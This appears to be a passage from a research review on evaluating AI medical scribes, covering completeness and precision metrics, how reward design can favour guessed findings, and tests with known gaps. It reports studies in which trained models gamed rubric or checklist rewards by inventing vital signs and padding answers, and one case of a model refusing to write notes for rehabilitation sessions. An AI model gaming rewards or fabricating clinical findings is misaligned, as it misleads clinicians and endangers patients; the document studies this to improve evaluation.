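With the prompt used in the audit, drafts contained 45.9% of the facts in the clinicians' notes, so about 54 of every 100 were missing. Based on the percentages in the table, about 35 of those 54 were only in the chart or never spoken, and the model omitted only about eight that were in the transcript. A scribe working from these transcripts alone could therefore reach at most roughly 65% completeness without guessing. To score higher, it would need access to the chart or clinicians who say their findings aloud, or it would have to invent facts.

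Cohen and colleagues call their percentages directional because the same family of language models wrote the drafts and assigned the causes, and no human relabelled the missing facts. Removing patients' identities also randomised some details in the clinicians' notes, which no draft could have matched. The audit also treats those notes as true, so if a clinician's template inserted "lungs clear" without an examination, the audit would count it as an unspoken finding that the draft had missed.

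The problem is hard to see on public test sets. The same model and prompt that scored 45.9% on real visits scored 86.7% on ACI-Bench and 81.5% on PriMock57, a British set of 57 mock consultations. One reason is that Yim and colleagues had removed much of the unspoken material from the ACI-Bench notes. Their annotators could trace 95% of the sentences in a sample of those notes to the conversation, compared with 84% in notes from 163 real family medicine visits. The remainder includes headings as well as unsupported content. A vendor's completeness score on ACI-Bench is a poor guide to how the same product would score against a hospital's own signed notes.

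### Errors in the public reference notes

According to Yim and colleagues, the visits in ACI-Bench were created for marketing demonstrations. An automatic system generated the notes that now serve as the answer key, experts checked and rewrote them, and imaginary chart entries were added for realism. Before release, four annotators marked unsupported text for removal, including blood pressures that nobody had mentioned and a list of ear symptoms the patient supposedly denied. They deliberately kept some details, such as "type II" after "diabetes", when deleting them would have spoiled the note.

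Many errors remained after this cleaning. Clinicians working with Gupta and colleagues checked 40 of the notes sentence by sentence and found unsupported content in 32. All 40 left out at least one fact from the conversation that belonged in the note. One reference note describes tenderness in the left wrist of a patient who came in with pain in the right arm.

The finding on omissions is more secure than the count of unsupported sentences. Clinicians who had not seen the AI judge's verdicts first found 44 unsupported sentences out of 1,878. The total rose to 102 after an adjudicator reviewed every disagreement between the clinicians and the AI judge. The adjudicator knew which side had given each verdict, and this could have inflated the total. But 44 is probably too low, because a second clinician who relabelled ten of the notes, also without seeing the AI's verdicts, marked more defects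 than the first had.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion to their census of three scribes, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared each of 53 PriMock57 notes and 45 ACI-Bench notes with its transcript. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the mean was 10.7 per PriMock57 note and 7.1 per ACI-Bench note. Including minor discrepancies, missing facts made up 56% of the PriMock57 total. Others were plain errors or lost uncertainty, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

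These counts come from a demanding standard, and Fox and colleagues acknowledge that a good, concise note can leave out facts from the transcript. In Moramarco and colleagues' study, five doctors also judged clinicians' notes for PriMock57 and found an average of 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions per note. The totals aren't directly comparable because this study concerned the subjective part of the note, but the doctors probably also applied a more forgiving standard.

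Errors in a reference note can lower the scores of accurate drafts and raise the scores of inaccurate ones. A draft loses precision if it correctly records something the patient said that the reference omits. If the reference contains an unsupported statement, a draft that correctly leaves it out loses recall, while one that makes up the same statement gains recall.

### How six guesses can improve a score

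Suppose a clinician's reference note contains 25 facts, 17 of which someone said aloud during the visit. The other eight came from the examination or the chart. Note A records 15 of the spoken facts and nothing else. Note B records the same 15 and adds six guesses, four of which happen to match unspoken facts in the reference.

| Source | Score | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference note, 25 facts | Recall | 15/25 = 0.60 | 19/25 = 0.76 |
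| | Precision | 15/15 = 1.00 | 19/21 = 0.90 |
| | F1 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Transcript, 17 facts | Recall | 15/17 = 0.88 | 15/17 = 0.88 |
| | Precision | 15/15 = 1.00 | 15/21 = 0.71 |
| | F1 | 0.94 | 0.79 |

Note B captured nothing from the conversation that Note A missed, but it scores higher when the notes are compared with the reference. Its four lucky guesses match the reference, and the gain in recall outweighs the penalty for the two unlucky ones. Note B scores lower when the notes are compared with the transcript, because all six guesses count against it as unsupported claims.

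Even if only three of the six guesses had matched the reference, Note B's F1 would have been 0.78, higher than Note A's.

A guessed claim can raise a note's expected F1 score even when the guess is more likely wrong than right. If the note has N claims, the reference has R, and M claims match, then F1 equals 2M ÷ (N + R). Adding a guess with probability p of matching increases N by 1 and M by p on average. The expected score therefore rises whenever p is greater than M ÷ (N + R), which is half the current F1. At Note A's score of 0.75, a guess raises the expected score if it has a better than 37.5% chance of matching.

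Normal findings easily meet that threshold in most clinics, since most patients have clear lungs and most have no leg swelling. A system that always wrote the usual finding would get credit on most visits but be wrong about the patients with abnormal findings, whom the next doctor most needs to know about. The algebra establishes that the incentive exists, but only experiments can show whether a model trained on such a score learns to follow it.

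Scoring against the transcript alone has the opposite fault, because it penalizes facts correctly copied from the chart. Suppose five of the eight unspoken facts were in the chart, and the scribe that wrote Note C could read the chart and copied all five correctly alongside the 15 spoken facts. Against the transcript, Note C's precision is 15/20, or 0.75, which looks hardly better than Note B's guesswork. Against the transcript and chart together, which hold 22 facts, its precision is 1.00 and its recall is 20/22, or 0.91. The agreed list of sources therefore has to include whatever parts of the chart the software could read.

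### What to report instead

Testers should report recall and precision separately, with the counts and the source used for each. Note B's result would then be reported as recall of 15 of 17 and precision of 15 of 21, both against the transcript. Readers can see from these counts that six of the note's claims are unsupported, which they couldn't tell from an F1 of 0.79.

Measuring recall requires a list of the facts that belong in the note, and clinicians don't fully agree on one. Moramarco and colleagues measured agreement among their five doctors with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0.67 is the lowest usually acceptable value. Alpha was 0.54 for the number of incorrect statements and 0.37 for the number of omissions. Some doctors wanted a thorough record, while others wanted only the most important facts.

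The length of the list can greatly change the score. A note that contains 20 of the listed facts scores 83% for completeness against a list of 24 and 61% against a list of 33. Completeness scores from two vendors who wrote their own lists are therefore not comparable. A buyer comparing products should use one list for all of them.

It is safest to write the list of facts before anyone has read a generated note. Fox and colleagues had language models extract facts from each transcript, used three more model reviewers to audit the results, and separated core facts from background. On consultations the researchers had written themselves, this method recovered 646 of the 650 facts on the human authors' lists. Its lists tended to be longer than theirs, so a clinician should still decide which items belong.

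Grading facts by importance makes the recall figure more useful, because a missing allergy matters more than a missing hobby. But the grading needs a written rubric. Two AI models that graded the same facts without one had a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A different pair that used a written rubric reached 0.66.

Reviewers should then look for each listed fact individually, since AI judges asked only whether anything is missing tend to overlook omissions. To measure precision, they should count each distinct claim once. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts in their corrected reference notes appeared in more than one place. If reviewers count every repetition as a new supported claim, repeating true statements can raise a draft's precision score without removing any fabrications.

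Note length is no substitute for these measures. In the notes Moramarco and colleagues studied, longer notes tended to have more incorrect statements and no fewer omissions, though most of the notes were written by models that are now old.

A comparison with the clinician's signed note is still worth reporting as a third figure because it shows how much the clinician had to add. Evaluators should sort the missing facts by cause, as in the Amazon audit, because each cause has a different remedy. The vendor can work on facts that the model dropped from the transcript. The hospital can connect the scribe to the chart so that it can retrieve facts recorded there. The clinician has to supply unspoken examination findings by saying them aloud, typing them in or answering a short question from the software.

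## Testing whether training for completeness adds unsupported text

A score that favours guesses causes harm only when someone uses it to train a model or choose between models. Developers now train models on scores like these, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured the effect. In the study that came closest to a direct test, a small model trained on a completeness checklist began fabricating vital signs. Two other teams trained note-writing models on scores that also penalised unsupported claims, and neither reported an increase in fabrication.

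### How a score changes what a model writes

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a judge scores the attempts, and the training software makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe the usual arrangement when the judge uses a rubric, or list of criteria. The judge, often another language model, scores each attempt on each criterion. The software then adds the weighted scores into a single number, the reward.

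Jhaveri and colleagues, who work at Oracle Health, used a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It repeats these steps for one visit after another:

1. The model reads the transcript and writes three notes. It picks its words partly at random, so the notes differ.
2. The judge gives each note a reward.
3. The software subtracts the average of the three rewards from each note's own reward.
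4. It adjusts the model so that the words of an above-average note become slightly more likely, and the words of a below-average note slightly less likely.

Each note gets a single reward, which doesn't identify the sentence that raised the score. Suppose one of three drafts of the cough visit scores higher because it contains "lungs clear". Step 4 makes everything in that draft more likely, including phrases that didn't affect the score. Over many visits, those other phrases appear about equally often in high- and low-scoring drafts, while "lungs clear" keeps appearing in the higher-scoring ones, so the model learns to write it routinely.

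The formula and the source of the list of expected facts determine whether adding "lungs clear" raises the reward. Suppose the transcript of the cough visit contains ten facts, and the doctor's own note contains those ten plus the blood pressure and "lungs clear". Two drafts each record eight of the spoken facts, and a third records the same eight plus "lungs clear".

| Reward | Drafts without the guess | Draft with the guess | Training makes the guess |
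|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, list from the transcript | 0.80 | 0.80 | Neither more nor less likely |
| F1, list from the transcript | 0.89 | 0.84 | Less likely |
| Recall, list from the doctor's note | 0.67 | 0.75 | More likely |
| F1, list from the doctor's note | 0.80 | 0.86 | More likely |
| Checklist item "examination documented", scored 0 to 2 | 0 | 1 or 2 | More likely |

An extra claim can never lower recall, and it raises recall whenever it matches an item on the reference list. If the list comes from the transcript, adding "lungs clear" doesn't help because nobody mentioned the lungs, but guessing at unclear speech still can. For example, if the patient mumbles his answer about smoking, a draft that calls him a smoker may match the list, while a draft that says the answer was inaudible can't.

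The precision term in F1 penalizes every claim the source doesn't support, which discourages the guess in the second row of the table. It doesn't penalize the guess in the fourth row, because the doctor's note supports it.

### A checklist that taught a model to invent vital signs

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) came closest to isolating a completeness target. The two lead authors did the work as interns at Abridge, an AI scribe vendor. The team had Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, write notes from ACI-Bench transcripts. A second small model scored each note from 0 to 2 on nine elements, including the review of systems, vital signs, examination findings and test results. This judge had access to the transcript, but its checklist covered only whether the note documented each element.

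The model wrote 16 notes for each of 16 visits, and the judge ranked them. Training then used pairs of these notes to push the model towards the two highest-ranked notes for each visit and away from the two lowest-ranked ones. Before and after training, the researchers had the model write four notes for each of 16 other visits. One of the 64 notes written before training contained three or more invented vital-sign values, compared with 15 of the 64 written after training on the checklist.

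In one visit, the doctor says only that the vital signs "look completely normal". A note from the trained model gives a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72, a respiratory rate of 16, a temperature of 98.6°F and an oxygen saturation of 98%. The checklist judge gave this note 18 out of 18. The prompt told the model to include only information stated in the encounter, but it also asked for a section headed "Vital signs".

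The researchers then tried to repair the checklist by having GPT-5.6 rewrite it after reading eight notes and comments on their errors from another GPT-5.6 model. In one version, the notes came from the untrained model, which seldom invents vital signs. In the other, they came from a model already trained on the faulty checklist, using a sampling method that favours its less common outputs. Both versions produced new rules against unsupported content, but the two sets had very different effects.

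| | Untrained model | Checklist repaired with the untrained model's notes | Checklist repaired with the trained model's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Completeness score from the original judge | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.852 |
| Overall quality according to GPT-5.6 | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |

The rules in the successful repair gave any invented vital sign the lowest possible score, so an invented value could not score higher than a blank. The other rules only capped or reduced the score. If an invented blood pressure still gets one point when a blank gets none, training still rewards inventing it.

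A developer who watched only the completeness score would have chosen the model that fabricates, since it scored slightly higher. A short pilot would not have revealed the problem either, because after 32 training updates both models had severe fabrications in only 0.5% of notes. Their rates diverged between 32 and 64 updates. Anyone checking a reward should therefore read notes the model writes after substantial training, because the untrained model may rarely make the mistake that the reward encourages.

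The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The researchers tested the unrepaired checklist in only one training run. For the failed repair, they averaged three runs, which gave the 19.8% figure with a 95% interval of 4.7% to 42.2%. GPT-5.6 counted the inventions, and no physician reviewed its counts. It probably made few mistakes with numbers, since it is easy to check whether anyone said "120/80". But the headline count leaves out phrases such as "normal pulse", so it understates how much text was unsupported.

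### Longer and less accurate answers to medical questions

Two larger studies trained models to answer medical questions. Their results apply only indirectly to clinical notes, because a model answering a question is allowed to draw on general medical knowledge, while a scribe must record only what happened.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B on rubrics written for individual questions. Three leading models from different companies then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without a rubric.

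The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without using the rubrics:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics are the likely cause. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. The researchers call this evidence correlational because they didn't rebalance a rubric and train again. They also ran each configuration only once.

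During training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. As answers to a given question met more of the "contains" criteria, they tended to include more claims and more incorrect ones, but the share of claims that were incorrect hardly changed.

These results came from training with a fairly accurate judge. With a weaker one, GPT-4o-mini, the model increasingly received credit it didn't deserve. The three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% by the end. The pattern also appeared in models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to the smallest models. Across all the training runs, about a third of the false credits came from treating something implied or missing as stated in the answer. A judge that makes this error would be a poor choice for training a scribe, since it would give credit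 for findings that a note doesn't contain.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding the criteria together. When scores are summed, a model can miss the one piece of advice that matters and make up the points on easier criteria. The study trained versions of Qwen3 with four and eight billion parameters on medical consultations. In the smaller model, coverage of the rubric criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on separate physician-written criteria, which the study calls appropriateness, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded the answers on both sets of criteria.

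The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to see how the reward score changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. An answer could therefore omit its most important advice and still gain points by mentioning one extra item. The trained model, given only "My baby has a fever", produced more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

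Grouping the criteria without rewording them, and counting a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9, which recovered about a third of the loss. The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group and adds a condition that voids the group, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8, still far below the untrained model's score. Making answers 42% shorter recovered almost nothing, so a limit on length would not have solved the problem.

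The invented vital signs fit both explanations. The original checklist had no penalty for invention, and a note earned points for vital signs regardless of what else was wrong with it. The successful fix changed only the criteria and still added up the nine scores. This suggests that an explicit rule against invented findings may do more to prevent them than changing how the points are combined.

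### Rewards that charge for unsupported claims

Jhaveri and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to write visit notes. The reward was a DocLens F1 score that checked each note against the conversation, so an invented finding always lowered it. Precision and recall both improved, including on ACI-Bench, which they hadn't used in training.

| Test set | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
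|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues like those used in training | 0.844 | 0.899 | 0.646 | 0.692 |
| ACI-Bench | 0.886 | 0.908 | 0.652 | 0.697 |

This is good evidence that training can improve completeness without a loss of grounding. It is weaker evidence about the absolute number of errors, because the training reward and the test used the same scoring method, and a model can learn to score well with the particular judge it is trained against. In a separate check on the ACI-Bench notes, GPT-5 counted fewer unsupported statements after training but preferred each set of notes about equally often for factuality. Even by the original measure, about one in ten of the trained model's claims on the first test set still lacked support.

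Olev and Alumäe (2026), in *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations*, describe the winning entries in a competition to write notes directly from recordings. Their models had about 3 billion parameters in the lightweight track and 24 billion in the heavyweight track. They first trained the models on example notes, then used reinforcement learning with the competition's metric, an F1 score for matching medical concepts. Reinforcement learning raised the score by 0.04 to 0.05 on the validation data.

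The organisers had another language model, Gemma 4 31B, check each claim in the submitted notes against the transcript. It marked 0.08% of claims as hallucinated in Olev and Alumäe's heavyweight entry, the lowest rate in the competition, and 0.25% in their lightweight entry. Olev and Alumäe had worried that the reward would teach their models to list plausible medical concepts. They conclude that the precision part of F1 was enough to prevent this, because the notes remained ordinary in length and concept precision stayed above recall.

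Their result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the precision term was responsible, because the team didn't train a model on recall alone and reported no hallucination rate from before the reinforcement learning. Guessing was also less likely to be rewarded than it would be in a hospital, because a language model had written the reference notes from the transcripts, so they should contain few findings that came only from an examination or a chart. The hallucination rates come from synthetic conversations, so they don't show how the system would do with a real doctor who examines patients in silence.

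### Why copying clinicians' text can increase invention

A developer can also train a model without rewards, using supervised fine-tuning to imitate what clinicians wrote. Training makes each word of a clinician's answer more likely given the source text. If the clinician used information that isn't in that text, the model learns to state things its source doesn't support, even though a professional wrote the example.

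In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B to write discharge instructions from a hospital's summary of the patient's stay. Clinicians who didn't know which system had written each text counted 29 hallucinations when the model had only a prompt, and 57 after fine-tuning on clinicians' own discharge instructions.

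| Type of error | Prompt only | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported condition | 8 | 15 |
| Unsupported procedure | 2 | 11 |
| Unsupported medication | 1 | 8 |
| Other unsupported detail | 10 | 16 |
| Contradicts the source | 8 | 7 |

The whole increase came from unsupported additions, while contradictions fell by one. This fits the likely explanation that the model learned to add unsupported details from its training examples. According to the study's annotation guidelines, clinicians don't write discharge instructions from the summary of the stay alone. A clinician might, for instance, mention a scan she saw in the chart. If the summary doesn't mention the scan, training on that pair of texts teaches the model to mention scans in discharge instructions, but nothing in the summary shows which patients had one. The study didn't test this explanation by removing such sentences from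 the training examples, so it remains an inference.

With the fine-tuned model, the clinicians' average rating for fluency rose from 4.05 to 4.53, while their rating for consistency fell from 4.08 to 3.03. A reviewer who judges a draft partly by how professional it sounds could easily prefer the less accurate system.

A scribe vendor that fine-tunes on transcripts paired with signed notes runs the same risk of teaching the model to add unsupported text, because signed notes contain examination findings and chart history that nobody said aloud. The vendor could remove those sentences from the training notes, or give the model the chart as well as the transcript. The risk depends more on the examples than on fine-tuning itself. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, fine-tuning on example answers raised appropriateness from 54.1 to 66.3, perhaps because a good answer to a general medical question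 doesn't depend on a source the model can't see.

Seethakantha and colleagues also trained a model to add less unsupported text. Software flagged medical terms in a draft that the source didn't support, the model revised the draft, and the researchers then trained the model to prefer the revised version. The count fell to 15, about half the number with a prompt alone. They didn't count omissions, so this model's instructions may also have left out more.

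### The missing experiment

The training studies differ in too many ways for anyone to combine them into a single estimate.

| Study | What the model wrote | Parameters | Who judged it | What an unsupported claim cost in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dandapanthula and colleagues | Visit notes | 4 billion | GPT-5.6 | Nothing, under the original checklist |
| Jhaveri and colleagues | Visit notes | 8 billion | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Lower precision |
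| Olev and Alumäe | Visit notes | 3 and 24 billion | Gemma 4 31B | Lower precision |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Answers to medical questions | 7 billion in the main runs | Three leading models | Little, because few criteria checked for errors |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Answers to medical questions | 4 and 8 billion | Mainly DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Nothing, unless a criterion forbade it |
| Seethakantha and colleagues | Discharge instructions | 8 billion | Clinicians | Nothing, if the clinician's text contained it |

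Unsupported text increased in the note-writing study where the reward didn't depend on whether text was supported, but not in Jhaveri and colleagues' study, where the reward penalized unsupported text. This matches the arithmetic. However, the two studies also used different models, training methods and judges, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. Only Seethakantha and colleagues had clinicians count the errors, and every model in the table is much smaller than the best models now available.

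No published study seems to have compared a recall-only reward, an F1 reward and a reward weighted towards billing by training the same model on the same visits with each. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that a developer could reweight their reward to suit a site's preferences, such as "billing completeness", but they didn't try it.

Such weights could undo much of the protection that a precision term gives. Suppose a reference note has ten facts, including one billable diagnosis, and a draft contains eight of the other nine and nothing else. With equal weights, adding a guessed diagnosis raises the expected F1 only if the guess has a better than 44% chance of matching. If the developer gives the diagnosis five times the weight of any other fact when calculating recall but does not change how precision is calculated, that threshold falls to 12%.

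A fair test would need four versions of the reward:

| | Every fact counts equally | Billable facts count more |
|---|---|---|
| Recall only | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| Recall and precision (F1) | Version 3 | Version 4 |

With only three versions, a rise in invented diagnoses under a billing-weighted recall reward could come from either the weights or the lack of a precision term. All four versions should start from the same model and use the same transcripts, prompt, judge and amount of training. Each version needs several runs because results can vary widely by chance. In the vital-signs study, the worst run with the failed repair had severe fabrications in 26 of 64 notes, well above the average for that version.

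The test visits should include examinations that the clinician doesn't describe aloud, abnormal findings, and topics that nobody raised. Clinicians should count the fabricated entries and omissions in each section without knowing which reward was used to train the model that wrote the note. Repeating the test with reference facts from clinicians' notes instead of the transcript would also be useful, because the source of the facts can affect whether guessing increases the reward.

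A prompt can also set a completeness target for a model, without any training. Asgari and colleagues tested 18 configurations of their note-writing system. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* gives their overall results as a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. These overall rates can't show the effect of an instruction to be thorough. A hospital that can edit its scribe's prompt could measure that effect by running the same recordings twice, once with the usual prompt and once with an added line such as "document every relevant detail". Clinicians would then count the unsupported claims in both sets of drafts.

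## Checking templates, empty fields and examination findings

A note template is another completeness target, and it also reaches the model through the prompt. If a hospital's template has headings for vital signs, lungs, heart, abdomen and allergies, the prompt pushes the model to write something under each one, whether or not the visit supplied that information. An invented finding raises template coverage as much as a real one does.

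### What goes under a heading with no evidence

A language model tends to write whatever usually comes next. In the notes it learned from, "Lungs:" nearly always has text after it, usually "clear". An instruction to include only what somebody said reduces this tendency but may not overcome it. The checklist-trained model that invented vital signs had such an instruction.

In the cough visit, the most likely result is a default normal finding such as "lungs clear". If the visit had taken place by telephone, the patient's remark that his throat looked red could have ended up under "Examination" as "throat red", as if a clinician had seen it. Many notes open with the patient's age and sex, so a model that has neither may make up both. If the review of systems has a line for each part of the body, the model may write "denies leg swelling" even though nobody asked about it.

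Models have trouble distinguishing findings a record denies from findings it doesn't mention, even when they aren't drafting a note. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) had two OpenAI models read hospital discharge summaries and fill in 17 fields with "yes", "no" or "not documented". Each model used three prompts that described the same fields in different words. The median kappa between prompts was 0.69 for one model and 0.68 for the other. Most of the disagreement disappeared when Murin merged "no" with "not documented", so the wording mainly affected whether a model recorded a finding as denied or as not mentioned.

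One of the three prompts was a questionnaire with a separate question for each field. At first, its answers differed from those of the other two prompts on several fields. In Murin's example, it gave "no" where the others gave "not documented". Templates also present fields one at a time, so they could cause the same mistake, although this study tested data extraction, not note writing.

### Telephone examinations and invented identities

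In one telephone consultation in the census of three commercial scribes, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. One scribe still produced a physical examination section that described the patient's rash. Fox and colleagues verified 42 findings of this kind in 10 consultations. Their searches overlapped, so the 42 findings amount to about 13 distinct errors.

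Two of the three products made these errors. The third made none in 282 notes, perhaps because it was better designed, but it also received written transcripts while the other two received replayed audio. All of these figures are counts, not rates, because the researchers had no reliable label for which other consultations took place remotely and couldn't work out how many telephone visits produced a note without these errors.

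All three products invented names and sexes. These inventions accounted for 93 findings, or about 49 distinct errors, in 34 consultations. A patient who gave his name as John Smith was recorded as "a 32-year-old woman". Another, whose name was inaudible, was recorded as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug.

These are also counts, not rates. None of the products had a patient record, which would normally supply the name and sex. Excluding only the invented identities lowers the share of notes with a verified failure from 31.3% to 27.3%. A hospital that connects its scribe to the record should see fewer of these errors, but they still matter there because they show that the products sometimes invent a missing detail instead of flagging it. Fox and colleagues didn't count how often the products flagged one.

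A smaller group of 20 findings, from eight consultations, covers negative history that nobody asked about and advice that nobody gave. In one case, the clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded that advice as part of the current visit. Another 13 findings involve vital signs that nobody in the clinic measured, or values that the scribe garbled. A patient's home temperature reading appeared as 13.7°C. A simple range check could catch that error, but it would miss an invented reading in the normal range, such as 37.1°C.

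### Comparisons between templates

In the census's one direct comparison, Scribe A, the product with no telephone examinations, wrote one note with a detailed template and one with a short template for each consultation. The detailed notes averaged 0.447 verified findings and the short ones 0.461, so the longer format didn't lead to more errors overall. This is a weak test of whether a required examination field produces invented findings, because Fox and colleagues didn't separate out headings that had no evidence behind them. Both templates tended to drop diagnoses that the clinician had stated (30 findings for one and 23 for the other), so a note format can also cause omissions.

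Asgari and colleagues saw a larger difference when they rewrote the template and the instructions together. Over 25 consultations, major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10. Both versions told the model to write "[NOT MENTIONED]" where the transcript had nothing. The better version also told it to:

- leave out any section with no information;
- mark a problem's status as "unknown" if nobody stated it;
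- put only signs, and not symptoms, under examination findings;
- include all important negatives that "the clinician has elicited".

The last instruction is a good model for other templates because it asks for thoroughness only on what the clinician asked about. The better version also included an instruction to be "highly detailed", and major hallucinations still fell from 4 to 1. However, one of its lines was "Always document if drug allergies are present or not", which leaves no option for an inaudible reply. The researchers changed many things at once, and the fall could easily be chance, so the result doesn't show which instruction helped.

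A template written for the wrong kind of visit can also cause a draft to omit content. Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, tried two prompts on 45 recorded rehabilitation sessions. One was for a narrative SOAP note suited to therapy. The other came from primary care and included example notes with headings such as "Review of systems" and "Physical exam". With the narrative prompt, drafts by the open model Qwen2.5-72B contained 27.1% of the claims in the therapists' notes, compared with 20.5% with the primary care prompt. On ACI-Bench, where the visits are mostly primary care, the primary care prompt did slightly better, at 78.4% against 76.8%.

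With the primary care prompt, a larger Qwen model at first refused to write notes for 28 of the 45 rehabilitation sessions, on the grounds that the transcript wasn't a valid clinical encounter. The researchers then added a paragraph forbidding refusals. A refusal is inconvenient, but it makes the failure visible to the clinician, unlike a note that forces a therapy session into the wrong headings.

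The two prompts also differed in their examples and citation rules, and Hossain and colleagues didn't count fabricated entries for each prompt. None of these comparisons isolated the effect of requiring a heading, or of using structured rather than free-form notes. A hospital will have to test its own templates to learn how they affect fabrication.

### A test with known gaps

The simplest test uses visits in which the tester knows that a particular fact is missing.

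1. Write a short visit with one gap, and a matching version in which somebody states the missing fact. The matching version exposes a scribe that avoids inventions only by leaving everything out.
2. If the product listens to audio, put the gap in the recording. Deleting a line from the transcript tests only the model that writes the note.
3. Run both versions through every template the clinic uses, several times each, because the output varies.
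4. For each gap, record whether the system leaves the field blank, marks it "not documented", asks the clinician or invents an entry.
5. Repeat the visits with a patient record connected, and include some records that conflict with the recording. The census couldn't test this because its products had no records.

| Known gap | How to create it | Acceptable draft | Fabricated entry |
|---|---|---|---|
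| No examination | A telephone visit in which the patient describes a rash | The rash under history, as the patient's description | The rash under examination findings |
| Silent examination | The doctor listens to the chest and doesn't comment | A blank, or a question to the doctor | "Lungs clear" |
| Inaudible allergy answer | Noise covers the patient's reply | "Allergy answer inaudible", or a question | Any named allergy, or "no known allergies" |
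| Unstated sex | No pronouns, and a name that suits either sex | "The patient" | "A 32-year-old woman" |
| Unasked symptom | Nobody mentions leg swelling | No mention of it | "Denies leg swelling" |

*Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (2025) describes a similar method from Amazon. The researchers systematically removed facts from transcripts to provoke hallucinations in the summaries. They used the results to test hallucination detectors, but the same kind of editing would also work for testing templates.

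Because the tester knows how many gaps there were, this procedure produces a rate that a buyer can use, such as an invented examination in 6 of 30 telephone visits. A product that invents nothing in 30 different visits could still have a true rate of nearly 10%, by the usual 95% confidence limit. Running a single visit 30 times doesn't count as testing 30 visits.

### What each response costs

Leaving a field blank keeps the note short, but the next reader can't tell whether the doctor forgot to ask, asked and got no clear answer, or examined the patient and didn't comment. An empty allergy field is the most dangerous, because a hurried reader may take it to mean that the patient has no allergies. Asking the clinician about a blank takes a few seconds. If the scribe invents an entry instead, it avoids that delay but can mislead everyone who relies on the note later.

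A "not documented" placeholder shows that information is missing, but it makes the note longer. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) compared two models on 250 synthetic dialogues. The frontier model, OpenAI's now dated GPT-4.1, averaged 3.44 placeholders per note, such as "Past Medical History: Not documented". A fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma with four billion parameters averaged none. At GPT-4.1's rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would read about 69 placeholders a day, and would probably soon stop noticing them.

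GPT-4.1 also scored higher for completeness (98.5% against 95.2%), and Fatehi and colleagues attribute part of that lead to the placeholders. This is a flaw in the score, because "not documented" adds no fact about the patient. Testers should give placeholders no credit for completeness and count those fields as empty when calculating template coverage.

The AI verifier in the study found 1 critical hallucination in GPT-4.1's notes and 13 in the small model's. The placeholders may not explain this difference, because the models also differ in size and training, and nobody ran GPT-4.1 without placeholders. In the one pair of notes printed in full, GPT-4.1 used four placeholders and the small model left those fields out. The verifier found every claim in both notes supported, so a model can leave out a field without marking the gap and still not fabricate anything.

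In all 250 notes, the study's small model used the heading style of its training examples instead of the one in the prompt. A hospital that adds "write 'not documented' if unknown" to its template should therefore check that its scribe follows that instruction. The study's accuracy score also treats unsupported pertinent negatives as ordinary documentation practice, so "denies leg swelling" wouldn't lower the score even if nobody had asked about it. A buyer should find out whether a vendor's accuracy figure counts such entries as errors.

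The best response depends on the field. An inaudible allergy answer is worth asking about, particularly if the doctor is prescribing something. A chest examination with no spoken findings is worth either a question or a marker such as "findings not stated", which is more accurate than "not examined". A symptom that nobody raised needs no entry, because the list of things a doctor didn't ask about is endless.

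### Asking the clinician

Cohen and colleagues at Amazon collected example questions from a clinical scribe, including "What was heard on lung auscultation?" A few words in answer would settle what the note for the cough visit should say about the lungs. The system they built drafts a note, asks a question of up to 20 words, gets an answer of up to five words and updates the draft. It repeats this until it reaches a limit or decides that no further question would help.

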